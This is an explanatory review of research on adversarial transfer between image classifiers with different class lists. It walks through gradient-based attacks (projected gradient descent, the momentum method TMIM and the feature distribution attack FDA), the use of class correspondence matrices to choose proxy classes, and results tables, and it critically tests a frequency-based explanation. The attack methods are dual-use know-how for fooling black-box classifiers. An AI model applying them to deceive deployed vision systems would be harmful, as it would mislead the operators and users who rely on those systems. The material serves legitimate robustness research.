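# Shared low-frequency and high-frequency features as an explanation of adversarial transfer between related image classes

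## Adversarial transfer and spatial frequency: the background

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make an image classifier (a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes) mislabel it. People usually notice no change, or at most a faint grain. Adversarial transfer occurs when the same perturbation also makes a second classifier, which was not used to compute it, mislabel the image.

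Most research on adversarial transfer pairs classifiers that have the same classes. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) paired classifiers that had no class in common. They found that a perturbation towards one class on the first model could produce a related class on the second. For example, the second model classified images perturbed towards "lizard" as "snake". They suggested that this happens because related classes share "low-frequency" features, such as the jointed bodies of beetles and spiders, and may also share "high-frequency" textures, such as scales. They presented this as an interpretation of their results, not as a tested hypothesis.

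### Computing a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that made a neural network output that label. AlexNet labelled photographs "ostrich" after changes hardly visible to the eye, though it had labelled the originals correctly.

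Such small changes suffice partly because their effects add up, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its *n* pixel values by a weight and adding up the products. An attacker who moves every value by a small amount ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises every product and increases the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so shifts too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks, though not linear, were close enough to linear for small shifts to add up in the same way. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph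 "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after each value was changed by about one brightness step.

Researchers normally fix the largest permitted change in advance. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. A limit of 16/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 16, about 6% of the full range, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. This kind of limit is called an L∞ bound. It doesn't limit how many pixels change, so a perturbation may use all 16 steps everywhere in the picture. Perturbations under the same bound can also differ in visibility. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) judged ordinary perturbations at 16/255 imperceptible, but they could see perturbations of the same maximum size restricted to smooth, slowly varying patterns.

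To find a perturbation within the limit, an attacker uses the model's gradient. A classifier has a loss, a number that is high when its output fits a given label badly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The usual procedure, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps along it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in one line, which with the current image marked in the gradient reads:

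$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after *t* steps, *y* its true label, θ the weights of the model and *L* the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, and α is the size of a step. The projection Π pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. With a limit of 16 and a step of 2, a value of 100 that rises at every step reaches 116 after eight steps. The ninth would take it to 118, and the projection returns it to 116. (The word "descent" is an accident of sign: climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

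Many different perturbations of one image work about equally well. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from random points within the limit, on small images of digits and objects. The runs ended at very similar values of the loss, but their end points lay far apart, at angles of nearly 90° to one another. An attacker therefore finds one of many possible perturbations, and the formula does not select for those that would also work on another model.

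The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which aims at any wrong label. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, the target class. The attacker replaces *y* with the target label and the plus sign with a minus, so the steps lower the loss for the target. The error rate is the share of perturbed images that a model mislabels, and the targeted success rate is the share that it labels as the target class. If a model mislabels 60 of 100 perturbed photographs of dogs, and labels 5 of those as the intended "crab", the error rate is 60% and the targeted success rate is 5%. A perturbation can therefore cause many errors while containing little that leads a model to predict "crab".

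### Transfer from one model to another

Projected gradient descent needs the model's weights, which the operator of a commercial classifier does not release. An attacker can instead compute the perturbation on their own model, the surrogate, and then try it on the target model, the victim. The American standards institute NIST (2025) lists this among the standard attacks on systems whose internals are hidden, and says researchers are still trying to understand why it works.

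Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in 2013. On handwritten digits, perturbations computed on a network with two layers of 200 units made a second network, with two layers of 100 units, mislabel 20.3% of the images. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in the second network. The rate in the opposite direction was 6.6%, so transfer between two models need not be symmetric. They also found transfer between networks trained on non-overlapping sets of digit images.

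On larger photographs, untargeted perturbations transferred much more often than targeted ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and five networks that all classified them correctly. With one of their methods, untargeted perturbations computed on one network produced error rates of 61% to 95% on the others. These perturbations were strong, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness steps, more than a limit of 16/255 would allow. For targeted perturbations, Liu and colleagues deliberately chose target labels far in meaning from the true label. Those made with existing methods almost never produced the target label on another network, but a large proportion did when each perturbation was computed on several surrogates together.

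Later work confirms the gap. In the experiment of *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), the mean expected rate of targeted transfer was 0.02, and no starting image had an expected rate above 0.6. The choice of surrogate also matters a good deal. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes a targeted attack that was largely ineffective when the surrogate was trained normally. The attack improved strikingly when the surrogate was trained to resist perturbations, though the gain shrank when the surrogate was too resistant. A low targeted success rate may therefore reflect the surrogate or the attack method, and need not mean that two models have nothing in common.

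In ordinary transfer, the surrogate and the victim have the same classes and usually the same training images. An attacker who wants the victim to output "crab" can aim at the surrogate's own "crab" class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also lists transfer between different learning techniques, and between models with different tasks, such as outlining objects and detecting them. Two classifiers with different lists of classes don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Liu and colleagues studied something close to this case when they attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose labels differ greatly from ImageNet's, and found that both targeted and untargeted perturbations transferred. But they knew neither the service's training images nor its full list of labels, so it is hard to say how its classes corresponded to the surrogate's.

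Experiments on transfer between related classes deliberately remove the class that the surrogate and victim would otherwise share. Suppose the victim has a class "big cat" but none for house cats, while the surrogate has "house cat" but none for big cats. The attacker cannot aim at the target class, "big cat", on the surrogate, so they aim at a proxy class, "house cat", and count a success when the victim predicts "big cat". Two models trained on the same pictures with the same labels can be expected to respond alike, but Inkawhich and colleagues used models that shared neither. Success in their setting therefore needs another explanation. The perturbation must add something to the picture that counts towards one class in the surrogate and a similar class in the victim, and the explanation based on low and high frequencies tries to identify what that is.

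### Spatial frequency and filtering

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, define it as "the rate of pixel value change". A clear sky that darkens gradually towards the top has low frequencies, while fine cloth, where light and dark threads alternate every pixel or two, has high ones. Most pictures contain both, and a mathematical transform can separate them.

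The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, sines and cosines of different frequencies, directions and strengths. The discrete cosine transform does the same with cosines alone, which suits digital images because all its results are ordinary real numbers. For a row of eight pixels $x_0, \dots, x_7$ it produces eight coefficients:

$$v_k = c_k \sum_{n=0}^{7} x_n \cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{16}, \qquad c_0 = \sqrt{1/8}, \quad c_k = 1/2 \text{ for } k \geq 1$$

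The coefficient $v_0$ represents the average brightness of the row, $v_1$ the slowest wave and $v_7$ the fastest. The inverse transform restores the row exactly. A low-pass filter keeps the coefficients below some cut-off frequency, sets the others to zero and transforms back, which leaves a blurred picture. A high-pass filter keeps the coefficients above the cut-off instead, which leaves fine detail on a flat background.

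The cutoff for "low" frequencies is a choice. Sharma and colleagues used images 299 pixels wide and high, and one of their low-pass filters kept the lowest 128 frequencies in each direction, about 18% of all the coefficients. They filtered only the perturbation and left the photograph unchanged. A low-frequency perturbation may still change a classifier's response to fine texture already in the photograph.

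Averaging neighbouring pixels is a cruder low-pass filter that can be done by hand. Sharma and colleagues also tried two related methods, smoothing an image and shrinking it before enlarging it again, and the results of their attacks matched those from the cosine filter. In a row of eight pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, pair-averaging groups the pixels into four pairs and replaces both members of each pair with their mean. The table shows what this does to four rows. Its last column uses the cosine formula to give the share of a row's variation (the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out average brightness) that falls in the faster half of the waves, $v_4$ to $v_7$.

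| Row | Before | After averaging pairs | Share in the faster waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad body | 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 15% |
| Fine stripes | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0.5 throughout | 92% |
| Leg one pixel wide | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0.5 0.5 0 0 0 0 | 66% |
| Coarse stripes | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 27% |

The low-pass filter leaves the broad body intact and blurs the fine stripes into an even grey. The leg is also part of the animal's shape, but it loses half its contrast and spreads to twice its width, so the filter does not simply keep shape and remove texture.

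### Why shape and texture are not frequency bands

Shape is the outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts, and texture is the repeated local pattern of its surface. Neither term refers to a rate of change, and the table has two exceptions to the pairing of shape with low frequencies and texture with high ones. Two thirds of the variation in the thin leg, which is part of an object's shape, is in the faster waves. Coarse stripes are a texture, but only 27% of their variation is in those waves, and the averaging leaves them unchanged.

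Averaging left the broad body unchanged only because its edges happened to fall between pairs. If the body moves one pixel to the left, to 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0, averaging gives 0.5 0.5 1 1 0.5 0.5 0 0, a body with soft edges. A sharp edge is an abrupt change of brightness, which no sum of slow waves can reproduce, so 15% of the body's variation is in the faster half. A low-pass filter preserves an object's rough mass and position but blurs its exact outline and surface.

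A texture's spatial frequency also depends on its distance from the camera. If a photographer moves closer until a snake looks twice as large, each scale is twice as many pixels wide and the skin's pattern has half the frequency. The same texture can therefore be fine detail in one photograph and a coarse, low-frequency pattern in another. An experiment that filters images or perturbations by frequency gives evidence about frequency. Applying its result to shape or texture requires a further argument about how large the parts and patterns were in the images used.

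Inkawhich and colleagues put both of their frequency terms in quotation marks, which suggests they use them loosely. They count "thin jointed appendages" among the low-frequency features. Taken literally, this is wrong for a leg only a pixel or two wide, which is mostly a high-frequency feature, but it holds for a spider photographed close up, where each leg is many pixels wide.

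## The 2021 experiment with models that share no classes

Inkawhich and colleagues presented their experiment at a workshop of ICCV, a computer vision conference. It extended *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), in which they trained two models with 15 classes each. The models shared ten class names but no training photographs. For example, both had a class "bird", which one learned from jays and magpies and the other from robins and chickadees. Perturbations computed on one model made the other predict the intended class for about 61% of images. They tested this only for the shared names, and in 2021 they used models that had no class names in common either.

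### Classes, photographs and models

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are narrow, with more than 110 for breeds of dog. Inkawhich and colleagues merged 150 of them into 30 broad classes of five each, following WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For example, "big cat" combines cougar, lynx, snow leopard, jaguar and tiger, and "house cat" combines tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian cat. Each broad class had about 6,500 training photographs and 250 test photographs.

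They then split the 30 classes into halves in two different ways. In each test they trained the surrogates on one half and the victims on the other.

| Test | Surrogate's 15 classes | Victim's 15 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | fish, bird, lizard, spider, hound, spaniel, house cat, insect, boat, small vehicle, mustelid, turtle, drinkware, fruit, instrument | crab, butterfly, snake, beetle, terrier, retriever, big cat, fungus, train, large vehicle, big game, monkey, clothing, sports ball, computer |
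| Test 2 | hound, terrier, spaniel, retriever, insect, beetle, butterfly, train, instrument, boat, turtle, crab, drinkware, fruit, monkey | house cat, big cat, lizard, snake, fish, bird, spider, small vehicle, large vehicle, computer, big game, mustelid, sports ball, clothing, fungus |

(Mustelids are weasels and their relatives. The class also includes skunks.)

They designed Test 1 to be easier than Test 2. In Test 1, the surrogate and the victim each have two dog classes, one cat class and one road-vehicle class, so several victim classes have an obvious counterpart in the surrogate. In Test 2, the surrogate has all four dog classes, while the victim has both cat classes and both road-vehicle classes.

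The two tests remove much, but not all, of what models usually have in common. The two halves of each test share no labels or photographs, but they do share concepts. For example, spaniels and terriers are both dogs, and beetles are insects, although the "insect" class contains only flies, bees, ants, grasshoppers and crickets. Both halves also come from ImageNet, so the surrogate and the victim learned from photographs that the same project collected.

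The surrogates were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, two common network architectures. The six victims were a ResNet-34, a ResNet-152, a DenseNet-169, a VGG19, a MobileNetV2 and a ResNeXt-50. They correctly classified between 93.6% and 96.8% of the test photographs from their own half.

Inkawhich and colleagues computed every perturbation on both surrogates at once, in ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 16/255. The usual reason for using several models together, given by Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, is that a change that fools several models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one of them.

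For each target class, the attacks started from test photographs of the other 14 classes in the victim's half, limited to those the victim classified correctly, about 3,300 in all. The surrogate therefore had no correct label for any of them. In Test 1, for example, an attack could start from a photograph of a monkey, although the surrogate had no monkey class.

### The class correspondence matrix

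Inkawhich and colleagues chose the proxy class for each target with a class correspondence matrix. They gave the victim clean, unperturbed photographs of each surrogate class and recorded its predictions. As a share of the photographs, each entry of the matrix is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\text{clean images of surrogate class } i \text{ that the victim labels } j}{\text{all clean images of surrogate class } i}$$

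The victim has no correct label for these photographs and no option for "none of these", so it assigns each photograph to one of its own classes. Suppose it labels 70 of 100 house cats "big cat", 20 "terrier" and 10 "monkey". The row for house cats then contains 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and twelve zeros. To attack "big cat", the attacker chooses a surrogate class with a large entry in the "big cat" column as the proxy. One target can have several proxies. For example, both "small vehicle" and "boat" had large entries for "large vehicle".

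The attacker needs some photographs of the surrogate's classes and must be allowed to submit a limited number of them to the victim model. The victim has to return only predicted labels, not probabilities. The attacker does all of this once, before computing any perturbation.

Inkawhich and colleagues ranked the target-proxy pairs using the matrix for one victim, VGG19, and attacked the strongest 11 pairs in Test 1 and the strongest 10 in Test 2. Those pairs cover nine of the victim's 15 classes in Test 1 and seven in Test 2. No attack in Test 1 tried to make a victim predict "computer" or "sports ball", for example. The success rates therefore describe classes with a promising proxy and are weak evidence about an average class.

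For each test, they printed the matrices of three victims (the ResNet-34, the DenseNet-169 and the VGG19). The pattern barely changes across the three. They inferred that the correspondences depend mainly on the data and only slightly on the victim's architecture, so an attacker who has found them once need not measure them again for a new victim. This is plausible, but they gave no statistic for the agreement. All three victims are also convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and they were trained on the same photographs. A network of a very different design might group the same animals differently.

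Inkawhich and colleagues call a large entry "clear evidence" that the victim has learned features that also occur in the surrogate's photographs. Something in a picture of a house cat must lead the victim to choose "big cat" more often than "train", but the matrix counts only labels, so it cannot show whether the cause is the shape of the ears, the fur, the pose or the background. The forced choice may also inflate some entries, since a photograph that resembles none of the victim's classes still gets a label. Inkawhich and colleagues allow for this, attributing the correspondences both to shared features and to the tendency of deep networks to over-generalise.

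### Two ways of computing the perturbation

The attacker chooses a proxy class, then uses the surrogates to compute a perturbation towards it. Inkawhich and colleagues compared a method that uses only the surrogate's final output with one that uses its intermediate layers.

The output method is the Targeted Momentum Iterative Method, or TMIM. Its objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\; H\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_{proxy}\big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255$$

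Here *x* is the starting photograph, δ is the perturbation and *f* gives the surrogate's probabilities for its 15 classes. *H* is the cross-entropy, which for a single intended label is the negative logarithm of that label's probability. It is 4.6 when the proxy class has a probability of 1%, and 0.1 when the probability is 90%. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore raises the surrogate's probability for the proxy class.

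TMIM is projected gradient descent with a memory of earlier steps. Dong and colleagues add the gradients up as the attack proceeds and move each pixel by the sign of the running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x H(f(x_t), y_{proxy})}{\|\nabla_x H(f(x_t), y_{proxy})\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The division scales every gradient to the same total size, so no single step dominates. μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and the 2021 experiment used μ = 1, so they didn't fade. Dong and colleagues argued that the plain procedure easily settles on a solution specific to the surrogate, and that the running total steadies its direction. In their tests of untargeted transfer from the network Inception v3 to Inception v4, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. The method won both the targeted and the untargeted attack competitions at NIPS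 2017, a machine learning conference.

The other method is the Feature Distribution Attack, or FDA, which Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*. A network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the output of the one before into a new array of numbers, called a feature map, and only the last layer produces class probabilities. For each chosen layer and class, the attacker trains a small yes-or-no classifier on the feature maps. It estimates the probability that a map came from an image of that class. The surrogate's own weights stay fixed throughout. The attacker then searches for a perturbation that raises these estimates at several layers together:

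$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \left[\, p\big(y_{proxy} \mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\, \frac{\|f_\ell(x+\delta) - f_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|f_\ell(x)\|_2} \right]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the set of chosen layers, and $f_\ell(x)$ is the feature map of layer ℓ. The probability *p* is high when the perturbed image's features look like those of the proxy class. The fraction after it measures how far these features are from those of the original photograph, relative to the size of the original features. FDA rewards both resemblance to the proxy class and distance from the original.

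The distance term had a very small weight η, one millionth for the ResNet-50, but it has a large effect. In the first FDA experiments, where the surrogate and victim had the same 1,000 classes, Inkawhich and colleagues found that adding the term raised targeted success from 12.6% to 24.3% for one pair of models. This is possibly because each step uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, so once *p* is near its maximum and hardly changes, even a very small second term can decide the direction. The distance term doesn't include the proxy class, so part of FDA's strength may come from disrupting the original object's features, not only from adding new ones.

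Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers without using the victims. They attacked one surrogate with examples made on the other and kept the combination of layers whose attacks transferred best, which had four layers per surrogate. In the ResNet-50, these were the outputs of blocks 12 to 15 of 16. In the DenseNet-121, they ranged from the 12th to the 54th of 58 layers. FDA's "intermediate" features therefore include some from close to the output.

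#### Why FDA should exploit shared features

Inkawhich and colleagues expected FDA to do better because TMIM depends on the boundaries between the surrogate's classes. A surrogate with the classes "house cat", "hound" and "boat" learns to separate house cats from hounds and boats. TMIM perturbs the image to cross those boundaries, which the victim doesn't have. FDA only makes the image's features resemble those of house cats. If the victim has learned some of the same features for "big cat", the perturbation should make it more likely to predict that class.

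In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich and colleagues had already suggested why different models might share intermediate features. They proposed that a network's earlier layers build features suited to the task and the data, while its last layers adapt those features to that one network. The best layer for transfer would then be one where the network has formed its concepts of the classes but has not yet adapted them much.

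Some of the 2020 results fit this account. Inkawhich and colleagues followed perturbations through the layers of a surrogate and a victim with the same classes. TMIM strongly affected only the surrogate's last few layers and had very little effect anywhere in the victim, while FDA changed the intermediate layers of both. They also added TMIM's cross-entropy term to FDA. This raised targeted success from 19.4% to 40.3% in one comparison where both models had the same 1,000 classes, but lowered it from 45.5% to 36.3% when the surrogate had 1,000 classes and the victim had 15. These results are consistent with the argument's prediction that information about the surrogate's output helps when the two models have the same decision boundaries and hurts when the boundaries differ.

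Wang (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, objects that information from intermediate features is not sensitive to the target label and does not produce targeted errors. This objection applies less to FDA than to methods that only push features away from their starting point, because FDA's small classifiers tie the features to a specific class.

#### What the comparison with TMIM can show

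FDA's lead over TMIM between models with no common classes may simply mean that FDA is the stronger method, so it is not in itself evidence that related classes share features. FDA also does far better when the models have the same classes. Inkawhich and colleagues measured targeted success rates of 38.6% for FDA and 3.0% for TMIM when transferring attacks from a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet-121 trained on the same 1,000 classes.

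Ten steps may also have been too few for TMIM. *On Success and Simplicity* attributes the poor reputation of simple targeted attacks to stopping after a few steps. It recommends more steps and a different loss, the logit loss, which raises the surrogate's raw score for the target before the conversion to probabilities. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), such an attack between one pair of ImageNet models had a targeted success rate of 31.4% after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the results of this simple loss as competitive with the best methods. These figures come from models with the same classes, so they don't show how well a longer output-layer attack would work between models that share none. But they do mean that TMIM's low rates in 2021 are only weak evidence that the output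 layer contains little of use to an attacker.

### Results in Tests 1 and 2

Averaged over the six victims, FDA produced more errors than TMIM for every pair in both tests. Its targeted success rate was also higher for 20 of the 21 pairs. The exception was "clothing" from the proxy "instrument" in Test 2, where FDA reached 8.2% and TMIM reached 8.5%. The table gives some of the averages.

| Test | Target class | Proxy class | TMIM: error rate / targeted success | FDA: error rate / targeted success |
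|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | spaniel | 27.6% / 13.8% | 75.4% / 69.2% |
| 1 | large vehicle | small vehicle | 26.3% / 6.2% | 75.8% / 65.3% |
| 1 | big cat | house cat | 29.8% / 11.3% | 74.1% / 54.1% |
| 2 | large vehicle | train | 29.5% / 8.1% | 60.8% / 44.8% |
| 2 | mustelid | monkey | 27.3% / 8.9% | 58.9% / 24.3% |
| 2 | house cat | spaniel | 26.0% / 5.1% | 59.7% / 22.5% |

In Test 1, seven of the 11 pairs reached a targeted success rate of about 25% or more with FDA, and four of those, including "snake" from "lizard", exceeded 50%. The best result, 69.2% for dogs, had an easier criterion than the rest. Both of the surrogate's dog classes corresponded to both of the victim's, so Inkawhich and colleagues counted either "terrier" or "retriever" as a success.

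The rates were lower in Test 2, where the best pair reached 44.8%. The mean over all pairs, calculated from the published averages, fell from 32.5% in Test 1 to 21.1% in Test 2. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the fall to the smaller conceptual overlap between the halves, which leaves fewer common features to exploit. That explanation is reasonable, but there are only two tests, and they differ in their targets and proxies as well as in overall overlap.

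The victims chose the target class more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes. With FDA, the victims in Test 1 mislabelled 63.5% of the images on average and assigned 32.5% to the target, where an even spread would give about 4.5%. Even with TMIM, which had a mean error rate of 27.1%, they assigned 7.3% to the target, where an even spread would give about 2%. However, real errors don't spread evenly, and a victim might label many kinds of distorted picture "clothing", whatever the proxy. A comparison with perturbations towards unrelated proxies would show how much of the success depends on the proxy, but the published tables contain only pairs with a strong correspondence.

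Inkawhich and colleagues compared their best rates with the roughly 50% that the strongest attacks reached between ordinary ImageNet models. That comparison makes the new results look better than they should, because the ImageNet models chose among 1,000 classes and the attackers picked their targets at random. The group's 2020 experiment with 15-class models is a closer comparison. In that experiment, a four-layer version of FDA reached 74.9% when surrogate and victim had the same classes and photographs, and 60.7% when they shared ten class names but no photographs. The best pairs in the 2021 experiment are in that range, but the average pair is well below it.

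Success also varied between victims, even though their matrices of class correspondences on clean photographs were similar. For "dog", the success rate ranged from 51.9% on the ResNet-152 to 84.7% on the VGG19, and for "large vehicle" from 48.8% on the ResNet-152 to 83.4% on the DenseNet-169. The high rate on the VGG19, whose architecture differs from both surrogates', suggests that a shared architecture is not the main cause of the transfer.

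Another experiment used the perturbations as starting points for an attack that submits many altered images to the victim and estimates its gradient from the responses. For "mustelid" from "monkey", the targeted success rate after 1,000 queries was 30% starting from the clean photograph, 55% from a TMIM perturbation and 81% from an FDA perturbation. Many perturbations that failed on their own had apparently moved the image closer to the target class. Part of the advantage may arise simply because an image that has already lost its original label is easier to push into any other class.

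### From objects to scenes

The third test used larger models trained on separate collections. The surrogates were three models trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The victims were three models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes in 365 classes, such as churches, playgrounds and campsites. Inkawhich and colleagues again built a correspondence matrix and chose 20 pairs of classes. Eight pairs match a class that appears in both collections, such as "barn", and the other 12 link different but related classes. Each result is an average over 5,000 images per victim.

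| Target class (Places365) | Proxy class (ImageNet) | Same class in both? | TMIM: targeted success | FDA: targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shoe shop | shoe shop | yes | 3.5% | 80.8% |
| fountain | fountain | yes | 8.9% | 71.4% |
| barn | barn | yes | 2.0% | 20.9% |
| campsite | mountain tent | no | 2.0% | 59.5% |
| bedchamber | four-poster bed | no | 10.2% | 55.3% |
| ocean deep | coral reef | no | 3.0% | 37.3% |
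| hot spring | geyser | no | 0.1% | 6.6% |

FDA had the higher targeted success rate for all 20 pairs. Its best result, 80.8% for "shoe shop", resembles ordinary targeted transfer because the surrogate also had that class. The best result without a shared class was 59.5%, for "campsite" from "mountain tent". FDA averaged 43.7% for pairs with a shared class and 26.4% for the others, but the two groups overlap widely. For example, the success rate for "campsite" was almost three times that for "barn", a class in both collections.

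The 59.5% for one intended class is far above what errors scattered across 365 classes would produce. Errors were also more frequent than in the smaller tests. FDA made the victims mislabel at least 75% of the images for every pair, and TMIM more than half. This may be partly because the classes are finely divided, since a small change in an image is more likely to turn one scene into a similar one in the model's classification than to turn "monkey" into "train".

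The pairs in this test are related because one class is often part of the other, as a mountain tent is part of a campsite or a four-poster bed is part of a bedchamber. Cats and big cats are related by resemblance instead. A scene classifier may use the tent as evidence for "campsite", so a perturbation that adds tent-like features could work even if the two classes don't look alike overall. "Shared features" therefore includes objects found in a scene as well as the body plans and skins that related animals have in common.

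### The explanation as first stated

Inkawhich and colleagues proposed the explanation based on low and high frequencies while discussing the class correspondence matrices, before they reported any attack. They noticed that the correspondences were mostly what a person would expect, with dogs matching dogs and boats matching large vehicles, and believed that several factors together produced them.

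The researchers were more confident about the low-frequency half of the explanation. They wrote that there is "undoubtedly some amount" of shared "low-frequency" features between corresponding classes, such as the exoskeleton and jointed limbs of beetles and spiders. They were more tentative about the high-frequency half, writing that corresponding classes "may" also share "high-frequency" textures, such as scales, to which the victim model responds. Citing other groups' experiments, they added that deep networks may even prioritize learning textures, in which case any shared "high-frequency" features could be especially important. They did not test their own models for this.

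As written, the explanation is about clean photographs. It addresses why a victim without a spider class labels a real spider "beetle". Applying it to perturbations requires a further assumption, which the paper states when introducing its method. If the victim treats images of the proxy and the target alike, then adding the proxy's features to an unrelated photograph "may" lead the victim to predict the target. The success of FDA fits that assumption, but the assumption does not specify which features the perturbation adds, so a perturbation towards "spider" need not contain anything like a jointed leg.

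The experiment also did not measure spatial frequency. Neither TMIM nor FDA has a term for it in its objective, and Inkawhich and colleagues did not filter the photographs or the perturbations. They could have obtained the same success rates whether the useful features were all low-frequency, all high-frequency or spread across the whole range. They also mention in their introduction the possibility that the two sets of training data share "adversarial sub-spaces", meaning directions of change to which models trained on either set are vulnerable. These directions need not correspond to any body part or surface pattern that a person would recognise.

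## What the beetle, spider, lizard and snake results show

Inkawhich and colleagues gave beetles and spiders as an example of shared "low-frequency" features, and lizards and snakes as an example of shared "high-frequency" textures. They also attacked both pairs, so their success rates offer a first check on the explanation. With FDA, the method that works on the surrogate's intermediate features, perturbations towards "lizard" made the victims predict "snake" for 56.5% of images, but perturbations towards "spider" made them predict "beetle" for only 5.7%.

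This looks like a point in favour of texture, but the two pairs differ in more than the kind of feature they share.

### Where the errors went

A targeted success rate depends on how often the victim abandons the correct label and on how often it then chooses the target. Dividing the targeted success rate by the error rate isolates the second part:

$$\text{share of errors on the target} = \frac{\text{targeted success rate}}{\text{error rate}}$$

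For "snake" from "lizard", this share is 56.5 / 69.8, or 81%. The table gives the same calculation for all arthropod and reptile pairs, and for boats and large vehicles. The rates are FDA averages over six victims, and the last column shows the lowest and highest share for any one victim.

| Test | Proxy class | Target class | Error rate / targeted success | Share of errors on target | Range across victims |
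|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lizard | snake | 69.8% / 56.5% | 81% | 62–89% |
| 1 | insect | beetle | 68.0% / 32.0% | 47% | 34–64% |
| 1 | spider | beetle | 45.9% / 5.7% | 12% | 6–22% |
| 2 | insect | spider | 55.7% / 44.4% | 80% | 70–85% |
| 2 | beetle | spider | 50.7% / 27.8% | 55% | 38–67% |
| 1 | boat | large vehicle | 59.9% / 2.1% | 4% | 1–11% |
| 2 | boat | large vehicle | 48.0% / 6.3% | 13% | 6–27% |

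If the errors were spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels, the target would get 7% of them. Most of the animal pairs are far above that. "Beetle" from "spider" is only a little above it on average, and slightly below it on one victim, the VGG19.

The VGG19 result is odd because that network had labelled enough clean photographs of spiders "beetle" to put the pair among the 11 strongest in Test 1. But when a perturbation pushed other photographs towards "spider", the VGG19 labelled them "beetle" no more often than it would have if its errors were spread evenly. The perturbation apparently added little of whatever had led the network to label real spiders "beetle".

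Perturbations towards "beetle" in Test 2 caused about as many errors as perturbations towards "spider" in Test 1 (50.7% against 45.9%), but 55% of the errors in Test 2 fell on the target class, compared with 12% in Test 1. Beetles and spiders both have jointed legs and exoskeletons, so the two directions should give similar results if those features alone produced the transfer. Some other difference between the tests must therefore affect how often errors fall on the target.

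Boats are a more extreme case. In Test 1, "boat" and "large vehicle" corresponded strongly, and perturbations towards "boat" made the victims mislabel 59.9% of images, but the victims labelled only 2.1% of images "large vehicle". That is 4% of the errors, about half the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the classes, and five of the six victims were below that expected share. The same victims could easily be made to predict "large vehicle", since perturbations towards "small vehicle" led them to do so for 65.3% of images. The failure occurred with TMIM as well as FDA. Under TMIM, the method that uses the surrogate's output, "large vehicle" also received about 4% of the errors.

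### Competing labels

The victim's other classes may explain part of the difference between snakes and beetles. This is an inference from the class lists, since Inkawhich and colleagues did not publish which wrong labels the victims gave when an attack missed its target class.

In Test 1 the victim models have three arthropod classes: beetle, crab and butterfly. A perturbation that adds jointed legs to a picture can push a victim model towards any of them, but only "beetle" counts as a success. Snake is the only reptile class, so features common to reptiles favour only that label. In Test 2 the victim models have a spider class but no crab or insect classes, so arthropod features favour only "spider".

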